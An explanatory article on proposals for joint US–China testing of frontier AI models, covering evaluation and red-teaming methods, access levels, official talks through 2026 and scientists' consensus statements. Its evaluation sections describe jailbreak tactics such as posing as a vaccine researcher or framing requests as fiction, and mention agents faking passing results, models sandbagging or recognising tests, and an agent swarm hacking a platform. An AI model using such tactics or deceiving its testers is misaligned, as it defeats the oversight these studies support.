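# Proposals for Joint US–China Testing of Frontier AI Models

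## What a joint test of AI models would involve

In joint testing, the United States and China would cooperate in checking frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level at a given time, for dangerous abilities, dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards. Since 2023, scientists, think tanks and members of the US Congress have published proposals for this. They range in ambition from sharing information about how each country tests to letting each country's testers examine the other's models. The two governments have held a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has announced a joint test.

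The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, with China slightly behind, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Those models can cause harm outside the country that built them. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) built by the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. But the two countries are also racing each other, and *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that each regards the other as the problem. A thorough test requires access to the models, which companies guard from competitors and governments guard from rival governments. Most of the disagreement between proposals is about how to handle this conflict between access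 and secrecy.

### Evaluation and red-teaming

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. To test hacking ability, for example, a tester builds a small practice network with a known security flaw and hides a string of characters in a file that only an administrator can open. The tester then gives the model a command line and instructs it to fetch the string. Scoring needs no judgement because the model succeeds only if it returns the correct string. Because the same model can act differently from run to run, the tester repeats the exercise, perhaps 50 times, and reports the share of successes.

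Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. If it succeeds in 10 of them, the measured rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Two laboratories could put the same model through the same 50-run exercise and get 14% and 28% by chance alone. Differences in the tools they give the model, the wording of the task or the time limit can widen the gap further. American and Chinese testers would have to agree on many such details before their results could be compared.

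Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards, is less orderly. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a tester how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The tester might then claim to be a vaccine researcher, ask in a language with few speakers, split the question into ten innocent-looking ones, or ask for the answer as part of a scene in a novel. If one of these works, the tester has found a way past the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and the developer can try to fix it. If every attempt fails, a more skilled tester, or the same one with more time, might still find one.

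A test's purpose matters more than its technique. A capability test, such as the practice network above, measures what a model can do with good tools and no restrictions. A behaviour test examines what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. For example, a tester might give an agent a tedious programming job in which it could fake a passing result, and count how often it does so. The attack on Hugging Face raised both kinds of question, because it was necessary to ask whether the agents had the skill to break in and why they used it on a real company. Behaviour is harder to measure than capability because cues that reveal a test may make a model act differently than it would in ordinary use.

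A test of safeguards covers a model's training to refuse certain requests, the filters that scan prompts and answers, and the monitoring of customers' accounts. The usual method is red-teaming.

It is easy to mistake one of these tests for another. A model that refuses every request to attack a network will score zero on the practice network, even if it is able to hack. The score shows only that the refusals held against one straightforward request, but it could be misread as a capability result showing that the model can't hack. A negotiator who receives the score without a description of the set-up can't tell whether the model was unable to attack the network or refused to.

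The two governments would also have to choose which risks to test for. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest three: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures such as defective code that could wreck critical infrastructure. Unlike the first two, reliability failures can cause harm without an attacker, for example when an engineer trusts a wrong answer. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to exchange testing protocols and red-teaming techniques for these risks.

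### What each level of access lets a tester learn

How much a test can reveal depends on how much access the developer gives the tester. This section takes one question, whether a model could break into an electricity company's network, and describes what testers could learn about it at each level of access, from the least to the most.

The most limited form of access is the public interface, the same chat window or programming connection that customers use. Testers call this black-box access because they can send prompts and read answers but see nothing inside the model. They can observe how the finished product behaves with its safeguards in place. If the model refuses to attack the practice network, they learn that it refused that prompt, but very little about whether it could have carried out the attack. They also cannot be sure that the developer left the model unchanged between test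 runs.

Testing through the same interface is more informative with the safeguards switched off. The developer disables the filters and may supply a version of the model without the training to refuse. Testing is still black-box, but a failure now indicates that the model probably couldn't do the task with the tools and instructions it was given. Serious capability testing starts at this level of access, and so does the need for serious trust, because the developer is giving the tester a more dangerous product than the one on sale.

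The tester can go further by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more on examples she chooses. A few hundred worked examples of network attacks may bring out a skill that ordinary prompting missed, showing her what a determined attacker could get from the model on a modest budget. Fine-tuning may also reveal sandbagging, where a model scores below its real ability on a test. If performance jumps after far too little training to have taught the skill, the model probably had it already. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface while keeping the model on its own machines.

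Testers could also be given access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine its answers. Being able to inspect or run the weights is called white-box access. It lets testers look for internal patterns that accompany an attack or that distinguish test scenarios from real ones, and compute jailbreaks instead of guessing at them. They can also take a digital fingerprint of the weights file and use it months later to check that they still have the same model. However, anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Letting testers inspect the weights on the developer's own machines reduces this risk, but they then have to trust those machines.

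The last and most intrusive form of access is presence inside the developer, where inspectors could interview staff and examine training records and logs of what the model did during internal use. They could find out things the weights don't show, such as whether the company uses a stronger model internally than the one it submitted, or whether its engineers saw warning signs during training and carried on. Inspectors could learn this without holding the weights, so on-site access differs from the other forms in kind as well as in degree.

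The timing of a test also affects what can be done about its results. Results that arrive before release can delay or change it. After release, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can still withdraw it or tighten the filters. An open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, cannot be recalled, and anyone can run, test or alter it. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that users can modify such models without the developer's knowledge, which makes the original safeguards hard to maintain. They add that almost all of China's models are open-weight, while most American frontier models are closed, according to ABC News. American testers therefore already have much more access to Chinese models than Chinese testers have to American ones.

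Even black-box access is politically sensitive. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026, three US government agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one's own model on the answers of someone else's. China called the accusation groundless. The dispute matters for test design because a foreign tester who sends a model thousands of prompts and keeps the answers is doing something that looks rather like distillation to the developer. Limiting the number of prompts, or what the tester may keep, would reduce this concern but also make the test weaker.

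### Parallel, joint and reciprocal testing

People use "joint testing" loosely for several different arrangements. In parallel testing, each country tests its own models and the two exchange methods or general findings. In joint testing proper, testers from both countries design or run a test together. In reciprocal testing, each country's testers examine the other country's models. Four questions are enough to distinguish one proposal from another: who the testers would be, what they would examine, what access they would have, and who would see the results.

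| | Parallel | Joint | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the testers examine? | Their own country's models | A model that both sides accept, which could be an open-weight one | The other country's models |
| Who would the testers be? | Each country's own companies or agencies | A mixed team, or two teams with one protocol | Foreign testers, alone or under the host's supervision |
| What access would they have? | Whatever developers grant at home | For an open-weight model, the weights; for a closed one, whatever its developer grants | Anything from the public interface to a visit |
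| Who would see the results? | The home country in full; the other side gets methods or general findings | Both countries, in detail or in summary | The foreign testers first, unless the host restricts what they can take away |

Parallel testing requires the least of either government. MacCarthy and Schonander take the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and add the condition that neither country should make its own testing depend on the other's. They see the talks as each side describing testing it would do anyway, not as a negotiation. Red lines or limits on release could come up only later, once there is some trust. The two countries need to share only their knowledge of methods, but if one reports that its own model passed, the other has no independent way to check.

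Verification is meant to close that gap. It means checking that a claim about a model or a test is true without relying on the word of the party that makes it. Reciprocal testing would be the most direct form, but it would also require the most access to a rival's technology. Several proposals look for an option between reciprocal testing and taking the other side's word.

Who sees the results of a joint test deserves more attention than it gets. A complete transcript of a model breaking into a network would show readers how to do the same, and a detailed report on a rival's model would reveal the rival's progress. The testers could protect this information by releasing only a score or a pass-or-fail result, but then the other side could not judge whether the test was sound.

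### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Diplomats classify contacts between countries by who takes part. Track I is official, between governments. Track II is unofficial dialogue between experts who do not speak for their governments, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. Track 1.5 mixes the two. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes one such meeting, held on 25 August 2026. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted roughly 40 participants, including Chinese officials, academics and American business figures. The participants called for cooperation on AI, trade, healthcare and food security. Most proposals for joint testing have come from Track II dialogues or think tanks, but only Track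 I talks can commit a government to anything.

Track I talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, where a technical American delegation met Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander treat this as a model of what AI talks can produce. Neither leader made his policy conditional on the other's, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

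Talks resumed under Donald Trump, who met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. However, Lim and Kok write that the two sides discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it.

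On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed, and said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later China's commerce ministry described the session as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI now shares a channel with tariffs, although MacCarthy and Schonander had argued in July for keeping the AI talks well away from export controls. That separation is awkward to maintain in a trade forum run by economic officials.

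Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also gives November for the next round.

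Unlike a test, an incident channel carries information after something has gone wrong, when both countries urgently need to establish whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism doesn't require strategic trust first, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. But the countries do need to agree on what "incident" means. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the text would define the word, and who would be the contact on each side. If the two countries can't agree on what counts as a serious incident, they will also struggle to agree on what counts as a failed test.

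In a speech on 10 November, before that month's meetings, Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' preview quoted him as saying he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This describes parallel testing, in which the two countries exchange methods but don't run a shared test or examine each other's models.

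Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics in its preview of the agenda, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: common standards for classifying and grading AI risks, the scope and procedure of incident reports, and a wider framework in which China and other countries would have a fuller say. Joint testing was not on the list. Shared risk grades would still be useful to anyone designing a common test, because someone has to set the threshold for how much danger is too much.

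Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, both sides also pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He did not mention testing in the remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even the military understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks,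 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The leaders' meeting was also separate from the next round of the AI dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), reported that both sides had confirmed that round for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published the date or an account of the session, if it took place. It is therefore unknown whether officials have exchanged even a test protocol.

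Tensions around the Shenzhen meeting make it unlikely that either government will offer deeper access in the near term. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump said at the summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments could still exchange test methods, since that would not involve regulating anyone or handing over a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

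## What the dialogues between Chinese and Western experts have asked for

Chinese and Western scientists signed a joint statement on how governments should oversee and test the most advanced AI models more than six months before officials first met in Geneva. They signed it at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four computer scientists convened in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum now runs the meetings. All five so far, held in or near Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, have ended with a signed statement.

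### The five IDAIS statements

The Oxford statement appears in full in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The signatories wanted governments to make developers register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. Frontier developers would also have to undergo "independent third-party audits" of their information security and the safety of their models, and give the authorities their risk assessments and "predictions about their systems' behavior in third party evaluations". The predictions would give a regulator a simple check on the developer. If a company predicts that its model can't break into a practice network and an outside tester watches it do so, the regulator learns that the company doesn't understand the model.

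Nineteen people signed, none of them from a company that builds frontier models. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI. Six worked at American institutions, including Russell, Ed Felten of Princeton and Max Tegmark of MIT. Most of the others were based in Canada or Britain.

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, take actions to gain undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of those lines. The rule on deception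 protects the tests, because a model that could reliably fool its testers would make the other four lines impossible to check.

The red lines list what to test for, but someone would still have to decide how much help with a weapon is "substantial" and which losses are "serious". The signatories recommended investment in "red teaming and automating model evaluation" and put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted countries to make market access depend on whether a developer's home regulations met global standards, "as determined by an international audit", which would examine the regulations rather than the models.

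Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, found "remarkable agreement" on safety between the two sides, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024). However, IDAIS's published list of signatories is lopsided. The Chinese signatories include the chief executive of the developer Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who specialises in AI governance. The only signatories from American institutions were Russell, his Berkeley colleague Dawn Song, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI. Nobody from an American frontier developer signed, even in a personal capacity.

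That changed in Venice in September 2024, when Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, also signed, along with Yao, Xue, Fu and several researchers from Chinese laboratories. The statement contains the most detailed design of the five, including audits before release by third parties with "sufficient access to developers' staff, systems and records" and an international body to coordinate national authorities.

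The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. According to the IDAIS summary, the signatories called for developers of advanced models to be required to carry out "rigorous safety evaluations, red-teaming, and both pre- and post-deployment monitoring". They also wanted "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that they signed on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. Signatories from the United States included Bowman, Russell, Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advised Elon Musk's company xAI. The Chinese signatories included a co-founder of the developer StepFun and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT),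 a research academy with direct government ties.

The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, also produced a statement. Both language versions appear in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). This time the scientists focused on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on criminals and terrorists as the likely users. They expected groups with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Criminals and terrorists are a common adversary for the two governments, which makes cooperation easier to defend at home. The protocol Bessent announced a month later was also about non-state actors, although there is no public evidence that the scientists influenced it.

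The London signatories asked leading AI countries to "develop domestic capacity to evaluate frontier AI systems for cyberattack capabilities", and to do the same for biological misuse. Where the English has "domestic capacity", the Chinese text has the slightly stronger 自主评测能力, roughly the ability to evaluate independently. Governments and developers would together set thresholds of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to make this binding, but did not specify whether it would be national or international. They considered delay particularly important for open-weight models. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang from China, Russell from the United States and Bengio from Canada among the signatories.

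The table compares the statements on the four questions that distinguish one testing proposal from another. The Shanghai entries follow the organisers' summary.

| | What would the testers examine? | Who would the testers be? | What access would they have? | Who would see the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Frontier models and developers' information security | Independent third parties | Not specified | Home authorities receive risk assessments; nothing on audit reports |
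| Beijing, 2024 | Whether a model could cross a red line | Developers, who carry the burden of proof; international auditors for national rules only | Not specified | Not specified |
| Venice, 2024 | Dangerous capabilities and the developer's argument that its system is safe | Developers, then independent third parties | "Sufficient access" to staff, systems and records | The home authority; nothing on foreign governments |
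| Shanghai, 2025 | Advanced models, before and after release | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| London, 2026 | Ability to hack and to help with biological weapons | Each leading country's own evaluators | Early access for authorities, in the case of biology | Not specified, though countries would share signs of AI-enabled cyber threats |

### Whether any statement asks for tests of the other country's models

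The scientists wanted parallel testing, in which each country would make its own developers submit to testing and the countries would coordinate their rules. The full texts from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London contain no request for American testers to examine Chinese models or the reverse, and the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement doesn't mention one.

A country could pass the "international audit" in the Beijing statement by showing that it has a suitable law and a regulator to enforce it, without letting any foreigner prompt its models. The London signatories asked for arrangements across borders and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. But they wanted the countries to exchange information about AI-enabled cyber threats, which is closer to the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 than to a joint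 test.

The Venice statement comes closest to calling for reciprocal checks. Its signatories hoped that research would one day produce methods that "allow states to verify safety-related claims made by other states". The statement does not specify whether the verifying state would run its own tests on the model or check evidence that someone else had tested it properly.

Within their own countries, though, the scientists wanted far more than either government has offered. Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices for testing, whereas the Venice signatories wanted developers to prove that a sufficiently capable model was safe before releasing it. They also considered giving outside experts the power to stop further training.

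### How the Venice design would work

Under the Venice design, a Chinese developer that had trained a new model would first have to register it with a Chinese safety authority and test it for dangerous abilities. The authority would compare the results with an early-warning threshold, which the signatories define as a level of capability suggesting that a model may be close to crossing a red line. Suppose the threshold for hacking is 10 successful break-ins out of 50 attempts on a practice network, and the new model manages 25. The developer would then have to do more than the limited further testing required for a model that managed only two.

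The Venice signatories wanted the developer to write a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other high-risk industries write them routinely. The signatories asked for one because they thought testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. A test might show what happened in 50 attempts, but in a safety case the developer has to explain why the model won't cause serious harm when millions of people use it. The developer might argue that its filters catch almost every request for help with an attack, and support this with red-teaming results, measurements of how often the filters fail and evidence that thieves couldn't easily steal the weights. For a very advanced system, the developer would also have to describe its own organisation, including whether staff have an incentive to hide bad news.

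The statement is less clear about how convincing a safety case must be. The AGORA database of AI policy documents reproduces a version that defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis "that would convince the scientific community". *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, reproduces a version in which the developer must instead show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". An American regulator could reasonably apply one definition and a Chinese regulator the other, and they would then approve different models.

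The requirement would also be harder to meet for developers that publish their models' weights, as many Chinese companies do. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can cite filters and account monitoring as evidence that the model is acceptably safe. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those protections, so its developer would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without them, which is difficult if the model can already break into networks.

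The authority would require an independent audit before release, and the auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. They might rerun the hacking test, interview the engineers who built the filters and look for bad results that the developer left out. For a model above the threshold, the government could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer releases the model or trains it further. This power to stop training is the strongest control in the design, but it is optional in the statement.

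After release, the developer and the authority would monitor the model, and automated checks would test whether the assumptions in the safety case still held. For example, if the safety case assumed that the model would never control industrial equipment and a customer connected it to a power station, the system should shut down safely.

The international body would not see the model at first. It would bring the national authorities together and make sure that each country had minimum measures for registration, disclosure and tripwires (conditions agreed in advance that trigger a response). It would also help to develop and audit national regulations, though Gardels' version refers to "eventual" auditing, which suggests that at least some participants expected this to take time. Later the body could set standards for verification and enforce them through incentives and penalties, including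 limits on market access.

The signatories hoped that this would lead to mutual recognition, in which each country would accept the other's approvals without repeating the work. Mutual recognition is common in trade, where it saves manufacturers from certifying the same product twice. For AI, each country would trust the other's regulator instead of testing the other's models itself. But a regulator with excellent rules can still go easy on a favoured company, and an audit of the rules alone would not catch this.

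The signatories didn't propose foreign testers, but the Venice design could include them in several places. The most direct is the audit. Auditors must be independent, but the text doesn't specify their nationality, so China could appoint an American firm or a mixed team to examine a Chinese model. A foreign scientist could also sit on the panel that approves a safety case, and might need to see only the document and its evidence, which would reveal much less than access to the model. Staff of the international body might also ask to observe a few national audits, since it is hard to judge a regulator by its written rules alone.

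Research is probably the easiest place to start. The signatories called for "international collaborations developing and stress-testing verification methods", funded by many governments and philanthropists. A team of American and Chinese scientists could practise those methods on an open-weight model, which has no secret weights to protect. They would learn how well the methods work before either government had to rely on them for a closed model.

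### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

An American auditor and a Chinese developer would also need to mean the same thing by their technical terms, and translation can easily introduce differences. The English text of the London statement warns that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Such a mistake does little harm in a concluding appeal, but it could change the meaning of a test threshold.

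The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have worked on this problem in a dialogue on AI and national security that began in October 2019 and has met twelve times. In the China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li, a recent international relations graduate, attributes the dialogue's survival through a pandemic, a trade war and changes of American president partly to its being funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation rather than by either government.

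The dialogue's main public product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, which the two institutions published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It gives American and Chinese definitions side by side instead of merging them, which is sensible because a merged definition can hide a disagreement. For example, if American experts defined a "frontier" model by its capabilities and Chinese experts by the computing power used to train it, negotiators would need to know this before agreeing to test "all frontier models". Otherwise, each side could leave out a model that the other expected to be tested.

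According to Li, the glossary defines "frontier model" and "autonomous capability" more precisely than either government does. But no official procedure brings its definitions into the work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Li proposes that NIST and its Chinese counterpart, the committee TC260, each appoint a liaison to the experts. The glossary involves no tests and requires no access to anyone's model, but it would be useful for writing a test protocol.

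### The Singapore Consensus on evaluation research

Singapore has brought together a wider group, including many of the people who signed the IDAIS statements, to agree on which safety research matters most. The first Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference in April 2025 and has 88 signatories from 11 countries, by Li's count. According to Euronews (2025), it called for more valid and precise assessments of AI models and for ways to test for dangerous behaviour, including situations in which an AI operates outside human control. It also called for research on the thresholds at which somebody should intervene. Xue Lan justified cooperation by analogy with nuclear accidents, which no government wants even in a rival's country.

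The second edition followed a meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, among them employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. Two came from CAICT. British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes that test AI also took part, but the list of contributors includes nobody from the US government, which would have to carry out any official American test.

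*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that model auditing is still immature, that developers game benchmarks (standardised tests) and that laboratory results often fail to predict how a model performs in real use. Some models now recognise when they are being tested. Scores can also depend heavily on the tools, memory and other software around a model, so testers should describe the whole set-up in their reports.

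Several of these research problems suit the two countries well. One is to develop safety tests that work across many languages. American and Chinese researchers could use the public interface to check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Mandarin. Another is to deliberately retrain an open-weight model to cause harm and measure how dangerous it becomes. Casper and Mindermann describe the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because published weights cross borders. They estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, so this work would cover abilities not far behind the frontier.

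More generally, they argue that even competitors can safely cooperate on risk evaluations, risk thresholds and some forms of verification. They point out that Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety while competing for the same customers. The comparison works well for thresholds but is less convincing for tests of hacking ability because, unlike a report on a faulty aircraft door, a realistic set of practice networks can also be used to train a model to attack real ones.

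Casper and Mindermann also limit their claim to research "outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". Much of what a thorough tester wants to see lies inside those areas, which is why they include secure evaluation infrastructure among the needs common to every risk they cover. It would have to protect the tester's secrets as well as the developer's, since testers may want to hide their questions so that the developer can't train its next model to pass. Casper and Mindermann treat the infrastructure as a research priority, along with chip-based mechanisms that could let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without exposing their secrets. They present their document as a scientific agenda, not as policy, and don't name an organisation to build or run the infrastructure.

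### Why begin with testing at home

The best argument for this approach is that almost any form of cooperation depends on it. A government that can't test its own country's models has no useful methods to exchange, and it can't tell whether a foreign method is any good. If relations break down, both countries will still have better testers than before. Starting with reciprocal testing instead would require each side to open its models first, and a dispute over chips or spying could leave them with nothing.

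Agreement among scientists may also make it easier for governments to act later. Nathan Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting, compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, which began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957. He credits them with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty and several other arms-control agreements. But the test ban, signed in 1963, covered only what each side could check from a distance. It left out underground explosions, largely because the nuclear powers couldn't agree on inspections inside each other's territory.

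There is little evidence that the AI dialogues have influenced policy. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a press release from FAR.AI, Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies, but he is a founder of the dialogues and gave no examples. Li is more sceptical about Washington, where the experts who attend unofficial dialogues rarely mix with those who brief Congress on competition with China. He also doubted that the two governments would set up any framework for AI cooperation under the Trump administration. They agreed to one in September 2026, but that doesn't show that the scientists influenced the decision.

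The main objection is that the scientists have left open who the testers would be and what they could see. An auditor from one country might spend a month at a developer's offices, running the model without its filters and fine-tuning it to bring out hidden skills, while an auditor from the other spends a week sending prompts through the public interface. Both could claim to have had "sufficient access" and report that the model passed. Mutual recognition would then treat the two results as equal, although the second reveals very little about what the model can do.

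"Independent" is just as open to interpretation. An auditor may be independent of the developer but not of the government, or the reverse, and neither government can decide whether to trust a result until it knows who produced it. Li notes that Western researchers wonder whether their Chinese co-authors are giving their own views, because Chinese AI governance institutions are close to the state. Chinese officials could similarly doubt an American auditor paid by the companies it audits.

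Vague wording probably made the Venice statement easier to sign. Employees of Anthropic and Zhipu might not have signed it if it had promised foreign auditors a copy of the weights. A short declaration is also the wrong place for a testing protocol. But the scientists have now met five times, and the London statement is more specific than earlier ones only about domestic testing. It doesn't cover what a Chinese authority would show an American one after testing a Chinese model.

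## Proposals to exchange test methods while each country tests its own models

Several American analysts have proposed that the United States and China each test their own models and share little beyond how they ran the tests. Testers from the two countries would meet regularly to compare methods. Bessent described this kind of parallel testing before the November talks, so it is the design closest to stated American policy.

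### What the countries would exchange

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), AI researchers Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries discuss how to look for risks but not what they find.

For red-teaming, testers from the two countries would discuss how to set up an experiment, how to use other language models as attackers in place of human experts, and how to test a model inside a larger product, such as an agent that browses the web. They would keep the attacks themselves secret. For example, an American tester could explain that her team has one model write 10,000 variations of a dangerous request, has a second model grade the answers, and asks a person to check 200 of the grades. She wouldn't disclose which variations worked. Her Chinese counterpart could then use the same procedure to look for weaknesses in a Chinese model, but he wouldn't receive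 a working jailbreak for an American one.

Knight and Singer also propose that the countries exchange information about wet-lab proxy studies, in which people do real or simulated laboratory work with a model's help so that researchers can estimate how much the model would help someone make a weapon. They would limit discussion of safeguards to tools that work outside the model, such as content filters and restrictions on what an agent may do. They would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

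In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks that ways of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator, are among the most valuable things the countries could share. He would decide case by case whether a technique improves safety more than capability. If it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. If the technical details proved too risky to discuss, the delegations could talk about their broader approach to testing instead.

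This rule works better for safeguards than for tests. A filter that blocks dangerous requests makes a model safer as soon as the developer installs it, but the effect of a test depends on what the developer does with the result. A developer that learns its model can help design a pathogen might add safeguards or delay the release, while a weapons programme might welcome the result. American officials would therefore have to judge the recipient as well as the technique, and they couldn't express either judgement as a percentage.

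MacCarthy and Schonander might have the countries share more than Knight and Singer would, since Knight and Singer would have each country keep its test results to itself. MacCarthy and Schonander want the countries to discuss testing protocols, alignment (here meaning making a model do what its users intend), and ways of keeping a model inside a safe environment. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly and might also promise to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. Each side would share its "perceptions, evaluations, and mitigation techniques" for a few specific risks, but MacCarthy and Schonander don't specify whether "evaluations" means test methods or results.

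Analysts also disagree about how much China could contribute. Sheehan points out that China has spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models, with technical standards written by people from industry, universities and government. He doesn't want the United States to copy the system, much of which exists to control speech, but he thinks American officials could learn from how it works. He also thinks some future breakthroughs in testing may come from Chinese researchers. Knight and Singer argue that Chinese regulators have concentrated on politically sensitive content and that China lacks the technical infrastructure to measure catastrophic risks. They want China to invest in that infrastructure because the value of an exchange depends on what each side contributes.

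If Knight and Singer are right, most of the useful knowledge would at first flow from the United States to China, and an American official would have to defend this to Congress. The obvious defence is that better testing in China could make Chinese models less dangerous to Americans. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, and US government tests have found that DeepSeek's models accept malicious instructions far more often than American ones do.

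### What would stay off the agenda

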